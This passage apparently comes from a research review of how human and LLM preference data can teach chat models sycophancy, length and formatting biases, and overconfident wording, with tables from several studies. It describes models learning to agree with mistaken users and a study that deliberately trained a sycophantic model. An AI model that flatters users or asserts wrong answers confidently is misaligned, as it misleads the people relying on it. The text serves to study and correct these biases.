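Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader against people twice. Three of the authors labelled 299 responses as inappropriate agreement or not, and the grader matched their majority on 275. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority did not, so it flags somewhat too often but missed nothing that the majority flagged. On 99 further examples with labels agreed by five experts, it matched the labels 92.9% of the time. In both checks, the people discussed their disagreements before settling the labels, which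 makes the human labels look more reliable than independent labelling would.

These accuracies apply to the yes-or-no flag, but the paper's main results use the seven-step scale, for which the evidence is weaker. In its remaining mistakes on the 99 examples, the grader mostly confused neighbouring steps, such as implicit and explicit validation. When two other language models graded the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more validating, or that the two tied, in only 54 to 61% of cases. Verdicts on single pairs are therefore unreliable. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable, and all three graders found a positive gap in every dataset.

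### Margins and ties

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Community Alignment offers four responses at a time, so they compared the chosen response with each of the other three. Their main measure is the win-loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response is more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it is less agreeable.

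| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. The margins from the other graders range from 7 to 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment, but the graders differ on whether HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena has the higher margin.

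The gaps are even smaller with the yes-or-no flag. Preferred responses were more likely to contain inappropriate agreement by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were less likely to contain inappropriate pushback by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak, and that the data do not support the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

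The ties make these gaps look smaller than the underlying preference. Two equally agreeable responses say nothing about the value of agreement, and as Shapira and colleagues showed, only mixed pairs can create a difference in reward between agreeing and correcting. Leaving out the ties, the published figures imply the following win rates:

| Dataset | More agreeable response wins | Response with inappropriate agreement beats one without | Response with inappropriate pushback beats one without |
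|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF, responses that wrongly agree win nearly as often as agreeable responses in general. The 2.3-point gap is small mainly because in 85% of pairs both responses wrongly agree or neither does. With the usual settings, optimisation could make a trait with a win rate of 55 to 58% much more common.

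That comparison needs some caution because the response that wrongly agrees may also be longer, clearer or more complete, and people may have chosen it for that. The 2026 margins account for whether the user was right but adjust for nothing else. The 2023 regression adjusted for some two dozen such traits, and accounting for whether the user was right as well would only require adding the validity labels. Nobody seems to have done this.

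Chatbot Arena visitors also voted heavily against responses that contradicted them when they were right. Even if that preference is reasonable, a model can learn from it to avoid contradicting users.

### When the user is wrong

An overall margin averages over very different conversations, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the comparisons by the validity of the user's claim and by its subject. If a message contained several claims, they classified it by the least valid one.

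| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

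HH-RLHF fits the reassuring reading fairly well. Its workers favoured agreement by about 15 points when the user was right, but by only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena the order is reversed, and the margin is largest, at 23.4 points, for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. An auditor who compared only the overall margins, +10.6 for HH-RLHF and +8.6 for Chatbot Arena, would have judged HH-RLHF slightly worse.

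The way Chatbot Arena collects votes may explain some of this. Visitors judge answers to their own prompts, and voting is voluntary (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). Someone who describes a quarrel and asks who was right is then voting on answers that judge their own conduct. HH-RLHF's workers were paid to play the part of a user and probably had less at stake. Community Alignment recruited people for a study of differing values, which may have made them more conscious of what they were rewarding. These explanations are plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the voters.

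The mix of topics accounts for only part of the difference. Nearly 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involve factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has far more examples about morality and the user's self-image. But Community Alignment's margins are also smaller on the same type of example, including valid factual claims.

The user's attitude also matters. When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. When users made a valid claim and seemed closed to disagreement, voters preferred the more agreeable response by 21.8 points. High stakes did not make voters consistently more careful. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

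The paper includes any slice with more than 100 comparisons, so some slices are small. At that size, with half of the comparisons tied, chance alone could move a margin by about 14 points either way. The −2.3 for invalid moral claims in Community Alignment is therefore best read as no clear preference, not as proof that these annotators punish flattery.

The results for Community Alignment also look worse when the analysis covers only its American annotators. On invalid factual claims, they favoured the more agreeable response by 10.1 points, compared with 3.4 on valid ones. The first figure comes from about 125 choices, too few to be sure that the difference is real, but one would hope to see the opposite. On contested claims about the users themselves, the same annotators favoured the less agreeable response by 14.2 points. Three of the paper's authors also helped to create Community Alignment,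 so an independent re-analysis would be useful. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which could help show how far the result depends on who took part. In India, for instance, men made up 69% of all annotators but only 54% of the balanced subset.

### How warranted agreement can teach a general habit

A model trained on human votes could become sycophantic even if an audit found that people reward agreement only when it is warranted. Agreement is easy to detect from the wording of a response, but detecting whether it is warranted requires determining whether the user is right. If users are right in most of the training pairs, the rule "agreement is good" predicts the labels almost as well as the correct rule, "warranted agreement is good", and is easier for a reward model to learn.

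In a hypothetical example, the user is right in 80% of the mixed pairs, where agreement wins 60% of the time, and wrong in the other 20%, where agreement wins only 45% of the time. The labellers favour agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong, as they should, though only weakly. A reward model that can distinguish the two situations gives agreement +0.41 points when the user is right and −0.20 when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish them gives agreement +0.28 points everywhere, because agreement wins 57% of all mixed pairs. It therefore rewards the chat model for agreeing with mistaken users, even though the labellers preferred disagreement in those conversations.

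Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the votes in any of the three datasets. Direct evidence comes from a different kind of training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and then work through the solution, but it also came to agree with users whose answers were wrong. This side effect usually shrank when the training prompts asserted that the user was correct, presumably because training then put less pressure on the model to learn agreement as a general rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same kind of data to produce a sycophantic model on purpose.

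These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, with no rejected responses, and their data included no mistaken users. Real preference data include some, and a large reward model will often detect the user's mistake. The effect should therefore be weaker in practice. It should be strongest on subjects where the reward model can't reliably distinguish true claims from false ones, as with the hard misconceptions in the 2023 experiment.

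An auditor who finds most of the margin on valid claims therefore still needs to check how many pairs have mistaken users and how clearly the labels favour correction in them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing the data by validity, openness and subject and reweighting it before training, so that it does not push the model to agree where correction is needed. In the made-up case, quadrupling the weight of the pairs with mistaken users would give the two situations equal total weight and reduce the overall win rate of agreement from 57% to 52.5%. This would weaken the reward for agreeing, but would not remove it unless the model also learned to tell the situations apart.

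### What is left of the 2023 finding

The newer audit and the 2023 one both find that people moderately favour the response that agrees more with the user on HH-RLHF, the dataset they share. In the 2023 regression, people also favoured more truthful responses. In the 2023 misconception experiment, people chose the correction more often than not, so the audit did not show a general preference for false answers.

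The newer work limits how far a preference for agreement can be taken as a preference for flattery. Much of what the regression measured in HH-RLHF was probably a preference for answers that rightly agreed with the user. The 2023 paper's finding also does not generalize across datasets of human votes, where the measured margins on invalid moral claims range from slightly negative to +23.4.

The summary "weak and mostly appropriate" fits Community Alignment as a whole and, more loosely, HH-RLHF, but not moral disputes in Chatbot Arena. It also relies on ties, which do not stop a model from learning sycophancy from the pairs in which the responses differ. Human votes remain a credible source of sycophancy but are probably not the only one, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that much of it arises before preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing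 a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models, an effect that no audit of the data would catch.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

When a language model replaces the human voter, the developer has to tell it what to reward, usually in a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics about desirable values can accidentally introduce sycophancy. They selected 20 values that seemed especially likely to do so, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony, from a catalogue of about 3,600 seen in real conversations with AI. They chose them by having a language model predict whether a judge who prioritized a given value would prefer a sycophantic answer or an appropriate one.

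Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but several rubrics came close to requiring it. The one for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a suppressed rubric that rewarded the opposite, typically accuracy and a willingness to disagree.

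The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics, and another on a neutral one. Each model wrote eight responses to every prompt, a judge scored them from 1 to 5 using the rubric, and training made responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but training did not use the human votes. After 1,000 steps, each model answered 3,328 messages written to get it to agree with a doubtful claim.

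The models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, and those trained with the suppressed rubrics 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end. Models trained with the neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so about two points of the difference come from emphasising the value and one from rewarding its opposite.

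This is a modest effect after a short run on one small model, and the researchers chose the values to find it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity, reduced it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often rubrics in commercial use cause the problem, but it does show that a rubric can state the bias openly enough for a developer to find it by reading the text before the judge labels any pairs. To find subtler biases, a developer would need a trial run on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

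## Length, lists and emojis in the chosen responses

The easiest audit counts surface traits such as length, lists, bold type and emojis. The counts are hard to interpret because long, well-structured answers are often better.

### The gap, before and after matching on length

Ten invented pairs show the calculation:

| Pair | Chosen: words | Chosen: list? | Rejected: words | Rejected: list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
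| 1 | 300 | yes | 140 | no |
| 2 | 280 | yes | 120 | no |
| 3 | 260 | yes | 150 | no |
| 4 | 240 | yes | 135 | no |
| 5 | 190 | yes | 200 | no |
| 6 | 180 | no | 185 | yes |
| 7 | 210 | yes | 205 | no |
| 8 | 150 | no | 155 | yes |
| 9 | 120 | no | 200 | yes |
| 10 | 170 | no | 160 | no |

Six of the ten chosen responses contain a list, against three of the rejected ones, so the chosen-rejected gap is 30 points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, convert such a gap into the accuracy of guessing the label from the trait alone. A guesser picks the response with the list and tosses a coin when both or neither have one:

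accuracy = P(only the chosen response has the trait) + ½ × P(both or neither have it) = ½ + ½ × gap

Here this gives 65%. A trait that carries no information about the label gives 50%.

The chosen responses are also longer, averaging 210 words against 165 for the rejected ones. To check whether length explains the gap, the auditor keeps only the pairs whose responses are nearly the same length, say within 10%. That leaves pairs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, in which two chosen and two rejected responses contain a list, so the gap is now zero.

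Matching by length discards half the pairs in this example and can also hide a real effect. If turning a paragraph into a list makes it longer, part of the list's appeal may come from the added length, and matching removes that part. So if the gap vanishes after matching, lists did not help between equally long answers, but labellers may still have favoured lists for their added length.

### Length as most of the reward

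Length was the first of these traits to be studied thoroughly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of answers to questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with synthetic pairs. The bias towards longer responses looks mild in all three. Always picking the longer response matched the label for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

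The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset and optimised a 7-billion-parameter chat model against it. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each bin. If none of the gain had come from length, the rise within bins would have matched the total rise. The rise within bins was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins, but a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model still gave only 15%.

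They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. The judges may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text and won only 48% of the time.

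The obvious fix is to balance the data, so that for every pair in which the chosen response is 20 tokens longer, there is one in which it is 20 tokens shorter. On Stack, this worked well. The reward no longer rose with length, and judges preferred the new model's shorter answers. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data was balanced.

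Balancing preference data by length can still leave a length bias, because it equalises the number of pairs won by longer and shorter responses but not how easy those pairs are to learn from. Singhal and colleagues examined how confidently reward models ranked each training pair and found that confidence stayed near zero for most of them. The pairs that the models ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer response had won.

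### Style terms in Chatbot Arena's regression

Matching uses only some of the pairs, whereas a regression can use all of them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the site's ranking:

ln(odds that A beats B) = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z compares the two answers on one countable feature, as (a − b)/(a + b), rescaled so that the coefficients γ are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The fitted coefficients were:

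| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length cuts the coefficient for lists by 72%, much as matching did in the invented table, while adding the formatting terms barely changes the coefficient for length. With both length and formatting included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place in the ranking and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

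LMSYS wanted a fairer leaderboard, but an auditor can use the same coefficients to describe the votes. The terms for model strength improve on simple matching by accounting for the possibility that better models also write longer answers, but they do not account for differences between one model's answers. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. LMArena's later extension, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and emotional tone. It has the same weakness because, as LMArena acknowledges, a positive tone may accompany better answers.

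### Seven formats in four datasets

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the count beyond length to six other features: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are…". They applied it to a mixture of public datasets called RLHFlow-Preference, to human votes from Chatbot Arena, to GPT-4's verdicts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, and to UltraFeedback. The version of *From Lists to Emojis* that appeared at the ACL conference in 2025 gives these figures for chosen and rejected responses:

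| Feature | RLHFlow mixture | Arena (human votes) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 167 / 140 | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Bold | 2.4% / 1.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| List | 15.0% / 10.8% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Emoji | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 1.1% / 1.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% / 15.9% | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
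| Link | 2.2% / 1.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 2.3% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.6% / 5.2% | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

Chosen responses are longer and contain more lists and bold type in all four datasets. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 favors most of these features more than people do. The largest gap, 26 points for bold type in AlpacaEval, is weak evidence for that because every AlpacaEval pair compares some model's answer with one by GPT-4. Whenever GPT-4's answer wins, the chosen response has GPT-4's own formatting. None of the figures are matched on length, and the Arena regression suggests that matching them would remove much of the gap for lists.

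These counts can be compared with what two models learned from the data. For each format, the researchers built 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for that format, and recorded which version each model scored higher. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture, preferred bold, lists, links and affirmative openings, and scored emojis and exclamation marks lower. The counts match the direction of all six preferences but don't indicate their size. Lists had a gap of 4 points and were preferred in 68.5% of pairs, while bold had a gap of less than 1 point and was preferred in 95.5%.

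Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, is a less encouraging case. It favoured exclamation marks in 72% of the test pairs, although they are rarer in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. It disfavoured bold and emojis, which are slightly more common in the chosen responses. These three biases run opposite to the data, although the paper calls Zephyr's biases consistent with it. Most of the differences between chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback are tiny, and a model's earlier training can easily outweigh them.

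### Five hundred pairs that favour lists

To see how much biased data it takes to change a reward model, the same researchers started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, excluding any that contained a list or bold type. They then added pairs in which the chosen response used one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each mixture and tested it on pairs that differed only in format.

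| Pairs added | Share of the base data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Each figure for bold comes from a model trained with only bold pairs added, and each figure for lists comes from a model trained with only list pairs added. Adding 500 list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and the first 100 produced most of that increase.

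The set-up made this easy because no other pair in the data contained a list, so nothing contradicted the added pairs. The two responses in each added pair were otherwise identical, so only the list could explain the label. In ordinary data, the response with the list is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, and the two responses differ in many other ways, so 500 biased pairs among thousands of mixed ones should matter far less. The result still shows that it is dangerous to judge a bias by the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. After the addition, about 0.7% of chosen responses contained a list and no rejected ones did. By the formula above, a guesser who looked only for lists would be right 50.35% of the time, and an auditor would probably dismiss the trait. As with agreement, the win rate among pairs that differ in the trait is a better warning sign, and here it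 was 100%.

### From the reward model to the chat model

The researchers next took a reward model that had learned both biases, from 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, and used it to train a chat model that had only been through SFT. They compared ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ordinary DPO trains once on a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, the improved model writes new responses in each of three rounds, and the reward model labels them.

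| Chat model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The two forms of DPO differ as one would expect, given that a trait must already occur before training can amplify it. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. If 0.4% of responses contain bold type, fewer than 2 prompts in 100 yield a response with bold, so the reward model's bias toward bold can affect few pairs in a fixed set. In iterative DPO, the first round makes bold more common, so the second round contains more pairs that differ in it, and the increase compounds. A count made on the original pairs cannot show this growth, so developers who train in rounds would need to repeat the count in each round.

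AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, would not have revealed the style bias. The model's win rate on it rose from 10% to 33% during iterative DPO, even after correcting for length. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4, also tends to rate responses with bold text higher.

The table does not show how much of the rise came from the injected pairs, because it has no run with an uncontaminated reward model. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with four reward models, including the one trained on the data without lists or bold type. Both formats became more common in all four runs, though the increases were generally larger with the biased reward models.

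### Why deleting the formatted pairs was not enough

The reward model trained on the cleaned data scored the bold response higher in 57.5% of the test pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this is only modest evidence of a remaining preference for bold, and the 51% for lists is no evidence of one. The chat model's drift toward both formats is stronger evidence that deletion was not enough.

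One likely explanation is that deleting training pairs removes the evidence about a format without teaching the model to ignore it. The reward model began as Llama 3 8B Instruct, which uses bold type in 54% of its AlpacaEval answers and lists in 68%. If it already associated these formats with good answers, no training pair was left to correct that. To teach the model to ignore a format, the data must contain formatted responses that lose about as often as they win against equally good plain ones.

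The other explanation is that lists correlate with full, orderly answers, as headings do with careful ones. Pairs without any lists can still teach a reward model to favour such answers, and many of those the chat model writes will contain lists.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that deletion also removed a substantial part of the training data and produced a weaker model, and they switched to a reward model with two separate outputs instead. Another option is to leave the data unchanged and suppress the format during training.

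### The habits of two models

All these counts concern which response the labeller liked. In delta-learning data, a gap can arise without any labeller. Curci and colleagues measured it by rewriting one dataset's responses with several pairs of models, always marking the larger model's response as chosen:

| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen response is longer | Median difference (characters) |
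|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an LLM judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 1B | 44% | −8 |

An auditor who measured only length would pass both OLMo pairs. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on one of the pairs, using formatting features such as bold type and hash signs but not length. On arithmetic word problems, it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models the figure was 100%, so formatting alone was enough to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

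Across four benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the judge-ranked data but lost 0.1 points when trained on data from single pairs of models. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more reliably on the single-pair data, which suggests that they were learning to recognise which model wrote each response. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average score for three of four trained models, but it remained well below the score with the judge.

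*Olmo 3* reports better results with the same method. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised its benchmark average from 51.9 to 57.6, and adding GPT-judged pairs raised it to 60.4. Strong stylistic differences between chosen and rejected responses evidently do not always prevent useful learning.

Labeling preference data with an LLM judge can make the trained model's answers longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) first ranked responses by the size of the model that wrote them, then had GPT-4o relabel them. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on the size-based labels.

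### How Ai2 shortened Olmo 3's answers

Ai2 chose its 100-token limit on length differences by building datasets with different limits, training models on each, and comparing the models on benchmark scores, answer lengths and staff members' impressions.

The model trained on the filtered data gave shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH, where longer answers help. But staff preferred it almost every time, and Ai2 chose usability over the scores. After later reinforcement learning, the model that started with shorter answers performed better, and its training was more stable. Ai2 conjectures that, at the 7-billion-parameter scale, a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response at this stage.

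Such a cap limits the size of the length gap but not its direction. If every remaining chosen response were 90 tokens longer than its rival, "longer wins" would still predict every label. An auditor should therefore recount after filtering and, if the longer response still wins too often, balance the number of pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses. Keeping both kinds of pairs also seems to help training. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), a model trained on a mixture of both kinds from UltraFeedback did better than models trained on either kind alone.

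### When the formatting is useful

The main objection to these counts is that length and structure often help the reader. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a proof that includes its intermediate steps is longer but easier to check. If labellers choose such answers for those reasons, removing the gap between chosen and rejected responses makes the model worse, as happened at first with Olmo 3's mathematics scores. The preferred length can also vary with the prompts. On the WizardLM test set, *ProDS* (2025) found that the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than the others.

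Some extra text and formatting adds nothing useful. One AlpacaEval prompt asks for the category of a news headline. GPT-4 preferred an answer that gave the category and then repeated the headline to one that gave only the category. In another pair, it preferred "Arts & Culture" in bold to the same words in plain type. The average gap for a dataset cannot distinguish these cases from ones where formatting helps, such as a recipe, so the auditor has to divide the prompts into those that call for a single fact, a procedure, a comparison or a piece of prose. A preference for lists is probably reasonable when the prompt calls for a procedure, but it is a style bias when a one-word answer would do.

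Dividing the prompts into groups also reveals gaps that cancel out in the total, as happened in HH-RLHF with the gaps for accepting the user's framing. Curci and colleagues point out that a model can distinguish between kinds of prompts and learn a separate shortcut for each.

Formats that the prompt explicitly requires need separate treatment. Curci and colleagues argue that a required marker should appear in both responses and so carry no information about the label. That holds when both models follow instructions. If the rejected response comes from a much weaker model that often omits the marker, the marker predicts the label because including it is part of following the prompt, and the auditor should not correct the difference.

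Where answers can be checked, the auditor can also keep only pairs in which both responses are correct and see whether formatting still predicts the winner. *From Lists to Emojis* gives an example in which two answers correctly calculated the shadow of a 60-metre building, and GPT-4 preferred the second, which used more formal notation. When the researchers put parts of the first answer in bold, without changing its content, GPT-4 preferred the first. The formatting reversed a judgment about the mathematics, although the new preference may have some basis, since bold headings may make a calculation slightly easier to read.

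## Confident wording and the people who label

A confident answer is better than a hesitant one if it is right. Confidence becomes a style bias when annotators reward it whether or not the answer is right. They can do this even if they don't like a confident tone. If the tone makes them less likely to notice a mistake, they will choose a wrong answer because they believe it.

### Mistakes in an assured tone

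Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under system prompts that the annotators never saw. One prompt told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Two more specified complex or very simple language. One group of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 responses overall scores from 1 to 5. A second group marked specific kinds of error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

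| System prompt | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simpler | 5.1% | 25.0% |

In responses generated without a special prompt, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. They reported less than a tenth as many in assertive responses and more than half as many in cautious ones. The complexity of the responses made little difference.

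The researchers' own rates are rough. They come from at most about 60 responses per prompt and each has a standard error of around 5 points, so it is unclear whether the assertive responses contained more errors. The cautious prompt also changed more than the tone. It raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves refusals out, but the remaining answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

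Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53). Part of this may be because good answers seem more assertive to people. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly called them irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although a response's factual accuracy does not depend on the prompt. People's overall impression of an answer evidently affects how they judge its details.

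### A penalty on hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the bias in preference data by searching HH-RLHF, WebGPT, a set of summary comparisons from OpenAI and a synthetic dataset for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of uncertainty, such as "maybe". They had expected chosen responses to contain more certainty, but both kinds of expression were slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72% for certainty, and 5.02% against 4.47% for uncertainty). Annotators penalised hedging but did not reward emphasis. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

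Such a penalty can still make a model sound surer than it should, because people take a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game about capital cities, 25 participants saw only the opening of each answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on the answer for nearly 90% of the plain openings, about the same as for openings that expressed certainty, and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones.

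A public reward model trained on the four datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between plain and hedged implies that the plain version would win more than 99% of the time, far more often than the counts suggest. But the test responses were fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so they are a poor guide to how the model scores complete answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) provides better evidence on that point. It found that all the reward models it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge, and that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. An automatic search for traits in HH-RLHF also found a penalty on uncertainty.

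Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the hedges were warranted. A model that hedges because it doesn't know the answer will often write a worse answer, and annotators are right to reject it. To distinguish this from a bias against hedging, an auditor would have to check the facts and look at the pairs in which one answer was wrong but unhedged and the other was right but hedged. Part of the gap may also come from the synthetic dataset rather than from human annotators.

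### Written justifications

Some datasets include annotators' explanations of their choices. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people judged each of about 40,000 pairs and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The NVIDIA researchers then counted keywords in these explanations. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of them, words about coherence in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%.

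The count has no category for confidence and lists "direct" under coherence, so an annotator who liked an answer for its confidence may be counted as praising its clarity. The justifications also reflect the instructions annotators received. Those working on programming tasks, who were told to check that the code had enough comments, mentioned length and detail more often than the other annotators (38.0%).

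A more basic problem is that people may not know why they chose a response. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of responses and explain each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some defended the response they had rejected. One participant had preferred a hedged explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response instead, which stated flatly that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

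The participants might have caught more of the swaps if they had still been able to see the two responses side by side. Still, an auditor should treat a justification as a clue to what the annotator noticed. A confident tone may have influenced annotators even if none of them mention it.

### What annotators read

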